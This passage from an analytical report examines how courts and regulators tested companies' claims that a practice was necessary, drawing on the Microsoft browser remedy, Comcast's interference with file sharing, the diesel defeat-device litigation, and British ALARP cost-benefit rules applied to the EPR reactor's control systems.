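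John Bennett, testifying for Microsoft, said that Felten's experiments did not show that the states' plan, which was harder to carry out, was feasible. He said the same of Windows XP Embedded, a version of Windows that manufacturers could assemble from components for devices such as cash registers. Stuart Madnick, another expert for Microsoft, argued that deleting code causes far more problems than removing users' access to it. Microsoft was paying both men, but their objection to Felten's program had merit, because the program had succeeded partly by leaving nearly all of the code in place.

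The number of products mattered too. Felten had removed one browser, which gives two versions of Windows, one with it and one without. If PC makers can separately remove n components, the number of possible versions is:

2 × 2 × ... × 2 = 2ⁿ, which is already 1,024 for ten components.

Kollar-Kotelly heard evidence that the states' proposal might lead to more than 1,000 versions. With that many versions, a developer could not rely on a particular function being present on a customer's PC, and several software companies testified that their products would get worse.

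The states also had to say which code Microsoft must delete. The government had not needed to do this in the first trial, since it only had to show that Windows could keep working without browsing. Kollar-Kotelly found that the states had no reasonable method for separating the operating system from everything else, a finding that eWeek's *Judge Goes Easy on Microsoft* also noted. She considered the task very difficult, even if not "technologically impossible", and did not think a court should redesign products.

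Her order instead made Microsoft let users and PC makers remove access to its middleware and choose a rival product to open in its place. In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, ex rel. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004), the D.C. Circuit quoted Jackson's finding that, for the user, uninstalling Internet Explorer was equivalent to removing it. This definition of removal had helped the government win the first trial, but now supported leaving Microsoft's code in place.

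Massachusetts, the only state to appeal, objected that Judge Jackson had dismissed Microsoft's warnings about incompatible versions of Windows. The D.C. Circuit replied that he had considered only the browser, while the states' plan would have split Windows much further. Massachusetts also argued that users might still open Microsoft's programs by accident. The judges expected this to happen less often under the order and saw no evidence that it would cost PC makers much.

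The two trials conflict less than they first appear to. Jackson decided that Microsoft could have sold Windows 98 without a working browser. Kollar-Kotelly decided that the states had not shown how Microsoft could safely delete a much longer list of products from later versions. Neither judge ruled on whether Microsoft could have designed Windows from the start so that its parts could be removed without damaging the rest. Testing that would have been the fairest way to assess a long-term necessity claim, but also by far the most expensive.

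### Comcast's forged packets

Nobody outside Comcast could build another version of the network, but customers could see what happened to their own traffic. In early 2007 Robb Topolski, a network engineer in Oregon, found that he could not share old recordings of barbershop quartets. He traced the failures to "reset" packets, short messages that computers use to end a connection. Comcast denied that it blocked file sharing.

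An outsider can detect this kind of interference by recording the traffic at both ends. If computer A receives a reset that appears to come from computer B, and B's record shows that it never sent one, something in between forged it. In October 2007 the Associated Press tried to transfer the King James Bible with BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. Two of three attempts over Comcast failed and the third started only after a ten-minute delay, while connections from other providers worked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recorded forged resets in its own tests.

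These tests established that the practice existed. Comcast then said it delayed some file-sharing uploads, but only during heavy congestion, to keep the network working for everyone else.

A single clear case of interference on an uncongested line would refute Comcast's claim that it interfered only during congestion. Customers could not see how busy Comcast's lines were, so researchers used the time of day as a substitute. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany put a test on its website that imitated a BitTorrent transfer and compared it with other traffic. In May 2008, the institute reported that it had detected blocking for 62% of 788 Comcast customers, at all hours of the day and night.

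The volunteers may have taken the test because they already suspected a problem, so 62% is not a reliable estimate for all customers. Comcast also objected that file-sharing traffic does not follow the usual daily pattern. This was plausible, since people leave these programs running overnight and a line could be full at 3 a.m. Road tests of diesel cars have a similar limit, because they measure exhaust emissions but do not show why the software allowed them.

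Comcast told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, that its equipment counted one-way uploads in each neighbourhood and intervened when they passed a fixed limit, regardless of the time of day or how busy the network was as a whole. Outside measurements had cast doubt on the company's original explanation, but it took this information from inside the company to refute it.

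### A different way to manage congestion

In August 2008 the FCC ruled against Comcast by three votes to two. It accepted that a provider may manage congestion, but said that a practice like Comcast's must be carefully tailored to an important purpose. Comcast's method hindered a customer who shared one small file at a quiet hour but ignored a neighbour who filled the line with video downloads. The FCC suggested that Comcast could slow down its heaviest users or charge them more, and told it to stop the practice by the end of the year.

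Comcast had already announced in March that it would change its method. The new system worked the same way whichever program a customer was using. It checked each neighbourhood's shared line over periods of 15 minutes. If uploads took up more than 70% of the line's capacity, or downloads more than 80%, it gave lower priority to customers who had used more than 70% of their own maximum speed during that period. They regained normal priority when their use fell below 50% of that maximum.

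During a trial in Colorado Springs in August 2008, the new system affected an average of 22 of 6,016 customers a day, or about 0.4%. This is strong evidence that Comcast did not need to single out file sharing, because the company chose the alternative for its whole network and would not have wanted one that failed. However, the figure came from Comcast, and no outsider could check how congested the lines would have been under the old method.

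In April 2010 a federal appeals court annulled the order because the FCC had not shown that it had legal authority over Comcast's network management. The judges did not question the measurements or the finding that the practice was poorly targeted. Comcast kept the new system after the ruling, but said in 2018 that it had switched that off too because its network had improved enough not to need it.

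## Engineering experts and the diesel software cases

A road test can show that a diesel car pollutes far more on the street than in the laboratory, but not whether different software would damage the engine. Courts have asked engineers to answer that question. A German court commissioned a study from several professors, while in England each side hired its own experts, who together filed more than 10,000 pages of reports. The engineers agreed on many points. How much their evidence helped the manufacturers depended on the legal definition of a defeat device, which is now narrower in England than in the EU.

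### Why manufacturers turned down the emission controls

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel. The heat also makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health and help form ozone at ground level. Hotter combustion and more oxygen both increase NOx.

Exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) reduces the heat and the oxygen. A valve feeds some of the exhaust, which contains little oxygen, back into the engine's intake. Engineers describe the amount as a share of all the gas that enters the cylinders:

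EGR rate = recirculated exhaust ÷ (recirculated exhaust + fresh air).

A higher rate generally reduces NOx, but the fuel burns less completely, so the engine makes more soot and uses more fuel. The engine computer balances these effects by adjusting the valve as the driver speeds up, slows down or climbs a hill.

Many manufacturers programmed this computer to reduce the EGR rate when the air temperature was outside a chosen range, known as a thermal window. The official European test took place in a laboratory at 20 to 30°C and lasted about 20 minutes. A car with a window of 17 to 35°C would therefore keep its full EGR rate throughout the test but reduce it on a winter morning.

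Manufacturers said that this protected the engine. Soot and sticky residues can build up in the EGR system and jam the valve, which may make the car jerk or stall. According to the English judgment on these cars, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), Renault's older diesel models had an average of about 6,000 incidents a month affecting the EGR system between August 2003 and August 2007. About a third of the more serious engine incidents involved a loss of power. In 2007 a car that a journalist was using to follow the Tour de France caught fire because its soot filter had clogged.

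This history is good evidence that Renault had a real problem to solve, but weaker evidence that any particular thermal window was necessary. Many of the incidents put nobody in danger, and Renault addressed the fault behind the Tour de France fire with a repair and a new air duct, which suggests that other solutions were sometimes available.

Volkswagen's original software, which started the scandal in September 2015, recognised the driving pattern of the official test and, on the road, switched to a mode with less EGR. When owners of those cars sued in England, nobody argued that the engine needed the switch. In a French case about the same kind of software, however, Volkswagen said that heavy use of EGR would clog the engine and shorten its life. It later gave similar reasons for the thermal window in the update that replaced the switch.

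### What officials knew before the cars went on sale

In the United States, a manufacturer must justify its necessity claim to the regulator before it sells the car. Its application must list every design element that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and alters the emission controls, and it must justify each one that makes the controls less effective. Officials can then ask for evidence while the design is still fairly easy to change. This system depends on manufacturers listing these elements honestly, but Volkswagen omitted its test-recognition software from its list. The regulator began to investigate only after researchers at West Virginia University had measured the cars' emissions on the road.

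The EU adopted much of the American definition of a defeat device in 1998, but did not require manufacturers to list and justify such software. For years, approval authorities relied largely on laboratory test results and on what manufacturers told them. Manufacturers had to describe how exhaust gas recirculation worked at low temperatures, but had no general duty to describe all their emission strategies until May 2016. By July 2017 they also had to declare that a car contained no prohibited defeat device. Such a declaration is weak evidence of necessity, because a manufacturer that interprets the engine-protection exception broadly can sign it in good faith.

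Under European Commission guidance from January 2017, a manufacturer that cited engine damage as a justification had to supply proof that the damage would be catastrophic, an assessment of how likely it was, and test results. The Commission did not accept long-term durability as a reason.

### The update that the German authority approved

Germany's vehicle approval authority, the KBA, approved Volkswagen's software update after concluding that it was not a defeat device, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, Court of Justice of EU rules Volkswagen's software update illegal*. But in July 2022 the CJEU held that the update's thermal window was a prohibited defeat device unless national courts found that it met a very strict test of engine protection.

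An environmental association, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, had meanwhile challenged the KBA's approval in a German court. The case first depended on whether an association could bring it, and in November the CJEU (2022) held that it could. The Administrative Court of Schleswig-Holstein then ruled in February 2023 that the update contained a prohibited defeat device. In a second decision on the update, in January 2024, the court said that manufacturers must do everything possible to reduce emissions before relying on the exception, which should be a last resort.

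Regulatory approval did not protect manufacturers from owners' claims. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that approval did not determine whether an owner could claim compensation. In 2025 it held that a manufacturer could not avoid paying by arguing that the approval had led it into an unavoidable error. In 2024 an English judge found that the German approval authority (KBA) had acted unlawfully when it approved certain Mercedes updates.

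The KBA's approval shows that officials examined the update and accepted it. It is poor evidence that the engine needed the thermal window, because the KBA read the law more leniently than the courts did, and a regulator's engineers may understand the software but still apply the wrong legal test.

### The EU test and the experts it leaves out

The CJEU built its legal test in two steps, the first in December 2020, when it ruled on the French case about software that recognised the official emissions test. According to Agence Europe's *Court says tampering with vehicle emission control systems is illegal*, the judges accepted only protection against sudden and exceptional damage as a justification. The risk must be immediate and create a specific hazard while someone is driving. Gradual clogging and ageing do not count, because they are foreseeable and part of an engine's normal life.

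The July 2022 rulings, among them the CJEU's *GSMB Invest GmbH & Co. KG v Auto Krainer GesmbH*, added the conditions that no other technical solution was available when the authority approved the car and that the device does not operate for most of the year. According to the CJEU's press release, it was not enough that the thermal window helped protect the EGR valve, EGR cooler or soot filter.

The "most of the year" rule can make expert evidence irrelevant. If a car reduces EGR below 15°C and the air is colder than this for 60% of the year, the manufacturer loses even if all the engineering experts agree that the engine needs the reduction. If the threshold is −10°C and the air is that cold on only five days a year, the court has to hear the experts. Austria's Supreme Court applied the rule in one case, holding that it did not matter whether a thermal window protected the engine because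 the window was active in Austria for most of the year.

The CJEU hears no engineering experts. It interprets the law on the facts that a national court sends, and those facts varied. In July 2022 the judges understood that Volkswagen's update reduced EGR to zero outside a range of 15 to 33°C. In November they were told that the car kept 85% of its full EGR rate between 11 and −9°C and lost all of it only below −9°C. An engineer would expect quite different emissions from these two cars. The Court found a defeat device both times because, under its reading of the law, even a partial reduction counts.

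A German court asked for a scientific assessment of whether diesel engines need such software. The professors who wrote it, including Christian Beidl of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Hermann Rottengruber of Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg, supported a general temperature-dependent control of the systems that reduce emissions. A study for a court has an advantage over a manufacturer's own report because neither side chooses the experts. But the general conclusion does not establish the temperature at which the window should begin. An engine that needs less EGR at −15°C may not need less at 14°C. Under the EU test, the manufacturer would also have to show that there was an immediate danger and no other solution.

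### Twenty cars in three laboratories

The English case gave engineers far more opportunity to present evidence. Vehicle owners brought about 1.6 million claims against many manufacturers, and the court chose to hear those against Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën first. Lady Justice Cockerill heard the evidence between October and December 2025 and gave judgment on 10 July 2026. Outsiders could follow much of the argument, partly because another judge had ordered in 2025 that the pleadings be unredacted.

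The parties first planned to test 52 sample vehicles and later reduced the number to 20. Technicians restored the original software in each car, and three British laboratories tested the cars on rollers and on the road. The laboratories recorded the emissions and the engine computer's commands. The claimants alleged roughly 40 kinds of defeat device, from simple thermal windows to software that timed the cleaning of a NOx filter.

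The programme could not isolate the effect of many of these devices, and some never switched on during any test. The cars were also old, and their emission controls had aged. The laboratories ran some tests at temperatures as low as −5°C, but the road tests took place in spring.

Even identical tests gave different answers. One of Mercedes's experts, Raoul Day, considered a spread of plus or minus 10% typical for repeated tests on the same rollers, and an expert for the claimants accepted that it could be that high. To see why this matters, suppose that a device raises NOx by 10% and that repeated tests of one car have a standard deviation of 5%, so that most results fall within 10% of the average. With n tests with the device and n without it, the standard deviation of the measured difference is about:

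5% × √(2/n).

If repeated tests have a standard deviation of 5%, the standard error of the difference between one test of each kind is about 7%, so a measured rise of 10% could easily be chance. With four tests of each kind, the standard error falls to 3.5%, and the same rise would be fairly convincing. (The 5% and 10% are invented.) The laboratories had time for very few repeats, so the judge treated small differences with caution.

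### What the rival experts could and could not settle

The claimants' basic argument was that less EGR always means more NOx. If so, an expert could find a defeat device just by reading the software. The manufacturers' experts replied that other conditions change at the same time. At high engine loads, for example, the exhaust contains less oxygen, so recirculating less of it can reduce NOx just as well.

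The tests supported the manufacturers on this point. The claimants had alleged, based on the software, that certain functions involving flaps in the air intake and the plugs that heat a cold engine made the emission controls less effective. Their own expert concluded from the test results that these functions did not have that effect, and the claimants dropped the allegation. Cockerill accepted that less EGR means more NOx if all else is equal, but refused to assume that it was.

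Experts were most convincing when they agreed with the other side, because their concessions hurt the side paying them. Dan Carder, one of the West Virginia University researchers who helped uncover the Volkswagen scandal, testified for the claimants against Ford. He accepted that exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) in cold weather can disturb combustion. He and two other experts for the claimants also accepted that engineers could reasonably program the same engine in more than one way. Ford's mechanical expert agreed that the official test did not cover all real driving conditions.

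The judge had reservations about some experts on both sides. She had ordered large cuts to a report by Thomas Heitz, the claimants' software expert, because he had strayed into mechanical engineering. One of his reports still contained a note in which his team argued for a "best case" result. Ford's mechanical expert seemed to have relied too much on its software expert, his former student. The judge rejected the claim that Day was a hired gun for manufacturers, but thought his career in the industry had shaped his view of how much freedom engineers should have.

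Questioning by barristers, which usually exposes weak evidence, worked less well here. Some questions were so detailed that the experts could not keep all the relevant facts in mind, and the barristers did not always understand the answers immediately. The experts also could not tell from the software why an engineer had chosen a particular threshold. Mercedes called none of its own staff to explain. The claimants asked the judge to infer improper motives from this, but she found most of their proposed inferences far too broad.

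### The narrower English definition

The claimants said that a car's emission controls had to work about as well on the road as in the official test, apart from narrow exceptions. Under their interpretation, software that briefly reduced exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) by a fraction of a percentage point at −10°C was a prohibited defeat device. Some manufacturers said that the law banned only software that recognised the test. Both sides accepted that the NOx limits themselves, 180 milligrams per kilometre for most of the older cars and 80 for the newer ones, applied only in the test.

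Cockerill largely sided with the manufacturers. Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026) explains that a defeat device must detect the test and have the purpose, judged objectively, of making the emission controls work better in the test than on the road. She also included software that detects the edges of the test conditions, since a manufacturer could otherwise escape the ban by choosing a slightly wider range than the test uses. Two signs of such software are thresholds close to the test conditions and the lack of a good reason for setting them there.

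Expert evidence influenced this reading of the law. Recordings from one Mercedes showed EGR rates between zero and about 45% within a single official test, so the car had no one "test rate" to match on the road. The judge also thought the difficulty of measuring each device's effect counted against the claimants' reading, because manufacturers need to know what the law requires. This second reason is less persuasive because much of the difficulty came from testing old cars against a deadline, and an authority checking a new model can run more tests.

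Because of Brexit, the judge had to follow the CJEU's 2020 ruling but not its 2022 rulings. She declined to follow *GSMB Invest* on thermal windows, partly because of a factual error. The Austrian court in that case had wrongly told the CJEU that diesel cars must pass a cold-start test at −7°C, and the CJEU took this as support for its view that the emission limits apply well below 15°C. The test did not apply to diesels and did not measure NOx.

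She also objected that the parties in *GSMB Invest* had agreed that temperatures below 15°C were normal in the EU, whereas the manufacturers in her court disputed what counts as normal. This criticism is weaker, because the average temperatures in the English road tests, held mostly in April and May, were about 11 to 13°C.

### Engine protection in the English judgment

Although the narrower definition resolved most of the claims, the judge also ruled on the engine-protection exception. She kept the 2020 requirement of an immediate danger but relaxed most of the conditions the CJEU had added in 2022.

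| Question | EU rulings | English judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the EGR system part of the engine? | No | Yes |
| Must the device both protect the engine and keep the car safe to drive? | Yes | No, either is enough |
| Does gradual clogging count as damage? | No | No |
| Can the exception cover a device that is active for most of the year? | No | Yes, if the car needs it |
| Does another technical solution defeat the claim? | Yes, even if it is expensive | Only if it was realistically available; cost can count but will rarely decide |
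| Who has the burden of proof? | German and Austrian supreme courts: normally the manufacturer | The manufacturer, but the claimant must prove the alternative |

The judge questioned the "most of the year" rule, asking why software that an engine really needs should become unlawful because the need arises often. The CJEU reasoned that the exception would otherwise apply so widely that the ban would have little effect. Both arguments have force, but the judge was concerned with what a given engine needs, and the CJEU with whether manufacturers should be selling engines that need so much protection in ordinary weather.

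The English test is close to American antitrust law in its burden of proof on alternatives. In American antitrust law, the challenger has to prove that a less restrictive alternative would work. The claimants suggested several technologies, including selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution into the exhaust and can remove more than 90% of the NOx once the system is hot. They also suggested a second EGR circuit, which draws cooler, filtered gas from further down the exhaust and so causes less soot. Renault and Nissan's older sample cars already had this circuit.

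The judge found this part of the case unconvincing. Both technologies were still new when manufacturers designed the older cars, and they cost more and took up space. The claimants also had not shown how a particular car would have worked with them. Carder said he "didn't think it was my job to design a new Ford vehicle". Edward Felten had answered a similar objection in the Microsoft case by writing a program, but building a car is harder for a legal team.

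The manufacturers had, however, built one alternative themselves. All of them later issued updates that let their cars use higher EGR rates in a wider range of conditions. The claimants listed the temperatures at which each car did not reduce EGR because of the air temperature, including these:

| Newer sample cars | Original range | Range after updates |
|---|---|---|
| One Mercedes | 10 to 37°C | 5 to 55°C |
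| Two Peugeot-Citroën models | about 18 to 31°C | about −1 to 31°C |
| One Renault | 17 to about 37°C | 8 to about 44°C |

These updates are better evidence about the original thresholds than a technology from another car is. If the Peugeot-Citroën engines can run safely with full EGR at 5°C after an update, they probably did not need the reduction at 15°C before it. The claimants also pointed out that the manufacturers had not changed the figures they gave authorities for wear on the emission controls, which suggests the manufacturers expected little extra damage. But clogging can take years to appear, and engineers may have learned how to make the wider range safe only after the first version.

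### How much depended on the definition

The High Court's own summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), identifies two strategies that broke the law. One changed how the engine injected fuel in some older Peugeot and Citroën cars. The claimants said that it started when seven conditions matched the fast part of the official test, and that a timer limited it to two minutes or less per drive. The other kept the coolant in certain Mercedes cars at a lower temperature. Mercedes removed this strategy in a December 2015 update.

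The judge found Mercedes's coolant device unlawful because of its purpose, even though NOx emissions did not materially change when a laboratory switched the device off and repeated the official test. According to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, she was not persuaded that the device had made a difference in the sample car. The same test result would have helped Mercedes under a definition based only on effect.

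Lawyers on the two sides describe the outcome differently. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) calls it a decisive win for the manufacturers on the central question. In Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain*, Martyn Day of Leigh Day instead stressed that other manufacturers had used "VW-style defeat devices" despite their denials. The campaign group Mums for Lungs thinks the claimants lost because the judge chose a much narrower definition than they had argued for (*The diesel judgment*, 2026).

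The judge's view of what would have happened under a broader definition only partly supports the campaigners. Most of the allegations would still have failed, some because the software operated only outside normal driving conditions and others because the claimants had not proved that it made the emission controls less effective. But more would have succeeded, including at least one against each of the lead manufacturers. She also defined normal conditions more narrowly than the claimants did, as those drivers commonly and regularly meet rather than almost any they might meet somewhere in the EU.

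The judge also held that owners can sue a manufacturer for breaching the emissions rules. She left the contract claims open until there is fuller evidence. In July 2026 Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals against the findings against them, and Leigh Day was considering an appeal for the claimants. The court had scheduled a further trial for October 2026 to decide what compensation or other remedies should follow.

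## Risk and cost calculations put to safety regulators

An operator that rejects a further safeguard is making a necessity claim, because it says it cannot reasonably make its plant safer. Under the British duty to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", it must show that the safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, gives its inspectors two basic questions to ask in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025): what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so? ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the everyday name for the duty to reduce risks.

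### A roadway in a coal mine

The "reasonably practicable" test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had been killed when an underground roadway collapsed. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, the owner was liable unless it could prove that securing the roof and sides was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal answered that only some roadways needed it, and that the Board had never weighed the cost of supporting those against the danger.

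The Board had priced the wrong alternative. A company can make almost any safeguard look unreasonable by describing the most expensive version of it.

Lord Justice Asquith wrote in *Edwards* that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, stresses in *ALARP "at a glance"* that the balance is weighted towards safety, so a safeguard that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also disregards whether the operator can afford the safeguard.

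### The calculation

Suppose a safeguard would avoid an expected harm of h per year, such as 0.0002 deaths. Let v be the money value placed on each unit of harm, T the remaining years of operation and D the disproportion factor. The operator can leave the safeguard out only if:

cost > h × v × T × D.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* includes a worked example of how much a company should spend to eliminate the risk of a major explosion at a chemical plant. The plant has 25 years left to run, and the chance of such an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year. The example uses money values from 2003.

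| Harm from the explosion | People | Value per person | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE considers a factor of more than 10 unlikely. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor.

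The choice of factor can decide the case. Suppose that a safeguard costing £50,000 would eliminate the risk (the price is invented):

| Disproportion factor | Most the company must spend | Must it install the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £9,283 | No |
| 3 | £27,849 | No |
| 10 | £92,830 | Yes |

The answer changes at a factor of about 5.4, even though the plant is the same. No statute or court has fixed this factor. The figures ONR gives its inspectors come from John Locke, a former head of HSE, who presented them to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 if the risk is low and around 10 if it is high.

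Intuition is a poor substitute for the sum. HSE calls it "obviously proportionate" to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. With the frequency and plant life from the worked example and a factor of 10, those deaths would justify spending only

150 × 0.00001 × £1,336,800 × 25 × 10 ≈ £501,000.

The £1 million is proportionate if the explosion is about twice as likely, or if injuries and other damage make up the difference.

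HSE also restricts what a company can count as a cost. Installation, training and extra maintenance qualify, but the company must subtract any savings and cannot use the price of a deluxe version. Oil that stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform is not lost production, because the company can sell it later. If the result depends on lost production, the company should show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the result. The company must count as a benefit all the harm that the safeguard prevents, including harm from accidents it was not designed to prevent.

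The frequency of a rare accident is usually harder to establish than these costs. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a safeguard's cost exceeds the limit by less than the uncertainty factor, HSE is not convinced that it costs too much, unless the company has already used the most pessimistic value. The £50,000 safeguard costs 1.8 times the limit for a factor of 3, so the company could not safely reject it. If the chance of an explosion were 3 in 100,000, the limit would rise to about £84,000 and the safeguard would be compulsory.

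### The control systems of the EPR

Neither regulator accepts a calculation alone. The operator of a nuclear site must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe. It must connect each claim, for example that a shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 times, to evidence such as test results.

British regulators used this structure to review the EPR, a large reactor designed by the French companies EDF and AREVA. HSE, which then regulated nuclear safety, looked first at the claims, then the arguments and finally the evidence.

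Two computer systems protected the reactor. The main one, built on the Teleperm XS platform, would shut the reactor down in an emergency. The second, built on Siemens's SPPA-T2000 platform, ran much of the plant in normal operation and also served as a backup. EDF and AREVA claimed that the main system would fail once in every 100,000 times the plant needed it, and the second once in every 10,000. Multiplying these figures gave a joint failure rate of one in a billion. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reports HSE's concern that this rate was so low that the designers could effectively ignore a joint failure.

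The multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently. In general:

P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(backup fails, given that the main has failed).

If a shared fault also disables the backup in one of every hundred cases in which the main system fails, the joint rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷. Both systems would then fail together a hundred times as often as claimed. (The one in a hundred is invented.)

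HSE told the companies on 16 April 2009, in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002*, that their reliability figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The same company had originally developed both platforms, and many data links connected them. Less critical systems could send signals that affected the main protection system, contrary to usual British practice. Industry standards normally allowed no claim better than one failure in 10,000 for a computer system. At Sizewell B, the operator had claimed a joint rate of one in 10 million for the most frequent faults with two systems, one of which used simpler hardware instead of a computer.

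EDF and AREVA had also tried more modest figures in their risk model. HSE concluded that believable figures would probably bring the plant's estimated risk close to or above the level it considered unacceptable. The plant's calculated safety depended on two figures that HSE did not think anyone could support. The safety case gave them little support because it rarely cited evidence for its claims, as HSE found in its *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*.

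In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators said in their *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* that the original design did not comply with the principle of independence, under which a safety system must not fail together with the control system whose failure it guards against. AREVA responded that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. It had a point, since the regulators had not shown that the protection would fail, but in Britain the designers were responsible for showing that it would work.

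### What the designers added

HSE had suggested a backup that did not use computers. The EPR under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland already had one, and HSE took this as a sign that such a backup was reasonably practicable. The comparison was fairer than most in the Apple cases, because both plants used the same basic reactor design. In its letter, HSE asked EDF and AREVA to determine whether they could reasonably provide the backup, without putting a price on it.

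They agreed to add it, and lowered their claims for the two computer systems:

| System | Original claim: fails once in | Revised claim: fails once in |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Second computer system | 10,000 | 100 |
| Backup without computers | (none) | 1,000 |
| All together, if independent | 1 billion | 1 billion |

The product is the same as before, but it no longer requires any computer system to exceed the accepted limit, and a software fault cannot disable the new backup. The companies also agreed that the main protection system would send data to less critical systems but receive none over the network unless they could justify an exception. They added displays and manual controls built to the highest safety class.

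Even three systems were not fully independent. In *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), ONR, which had taken over from HSE, noted that the three systems shared some equipment for processing sensor signals. A fault in that equipment could have affected all three, and the designers proposed using different types.

The lower claim for the main system was also much easier to test. If a system passes n realistic tests without a failure, the confidence that its failure probability is below p is:

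1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Showing a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests. EDF and AREVA planned 50,000, including a run of 46,500 on one of the system's four divisions. The original claim of 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 460,000 tests, and testing the joint claim of 1 in a billion directly would have taken 4.6 billion. These figures hold only if the tests resemble real emergencies, which is difficult to ensure for events that have rarely or never happened.

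HSE closed the issue in November 2010 and moved the unfinished work to a less serious category. In March 2013 ONR judged the safety case for the control systems adequate. Its inspectors had checked samples of the case, and the companies had not yet produced a detailed design for some of the equipment.

### When nobody knows the failure rate

The operator supplies most of the numbers, and any error in the estimated accident rate changes the result proportionally. If an explosion is 100 times as likely as the company's engineers think, the safeguard is worth 100 times as much, and a disproportion factor of 10 cannot make up for the mistake. The calculation also leaves out any accident that nobody has thought of. Engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a common type of valve fails, but new software has no such history, and neither do the AI models whose developers now publish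 risk reports.

The burden of proof partly makes up for this. An operator that cannot support its claim of a low failure rate may not be able to rely on it, as happened to EDF and AREVA. Established good practice also helps, because it often specifies which safeguards to install, so that no estimate of probability is needed. HSE does not accept a cost calculation as a reason to depart from good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. A calculation also cannot justify an intolerable risk.

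ONR acknowledges that good practice is less helpful in novel cases, and failure rates are often least certain in those cases. The EPR's reviewers could cite Sizewell B and Olkiluoto as examples. Without such examples, HSE could still have rejected the reliability claims, but would have found it harder to say what the designers should build instead.

A heavy burden of proof on the operator can also lead to waste, because the operator may find it easier to install a nearly useless safeguard than to prove it useless. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government complained of excessive caution in the nuclear industry and called safety cases "excessively detailed". One of its examples was ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year for members of the public near nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. Reed Smith's *UK government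 issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* notes that Hinkley Point C, the EPR plant under construction in England, had to have some protections that similar plants in France and Finland did not. This comparison is weak evidence against the control system changes, because regulators in all three countries asked for improvements.

The legal test is also in dispute. In Baker v Quantum (2011), a Supreme Court judge called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute (Burges Salmon, *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*). In November 2025, a government taskforce recommended that safeguards should only have to be proportionate. The government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that by September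 2026 departments were behind schedule on the taskforce's recommendations, including the clarification of risk definitions. If courts took "proportionate" to mean a factor close to 1, the chemical company in HSE's example could refuse any safeguard that cost much more than £9,300.

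## Internal records and access to them

Employees usually write emails, design documents and meeting notes for each other, often before any dispute begins, whereas operators prepare safety cases and cost calculations for a regulator to read. These internal records can show why a company adopted a practice, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them.

### Motive and necessity

Whether a practice is technically necessary depends on how well different designs perform, not on the company's motive. Suppose the payment service that bans altered phones needs to stop 95 of every 100 attacks, and an engineer's memo in its files reports that hardware keys stopped 96 of every 100 in a trial. That memo is strong evidence that the ban is unnecessary. A memo in which a manager is pleased that the ban will shut out a rival's app is more embarrassing, but it doesn't show that any other design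 would work.

Companies often have mixed motives, since a practice that protects customers may also make money. Evidence of a commercial motive is mainly a reason to distrust the company's unproven claims. The date of a document can be more useful. If nobody at the company mentioned security until a rival complained, security was probably not the reason for the practice, though it might still justify it.

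### Apple's commission on purchases outside the App Store

Epic lost most of its 2021 case against Apple but won an injunction over payments. Apple could no longer stop developers from using buttons, links or "other calls to action" to send customers to other ways of paying. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed links but charged a 27% commission on what customers bought within seven days of following one. It also restricted the design of the links and showed customers a warning screen before they left the app.

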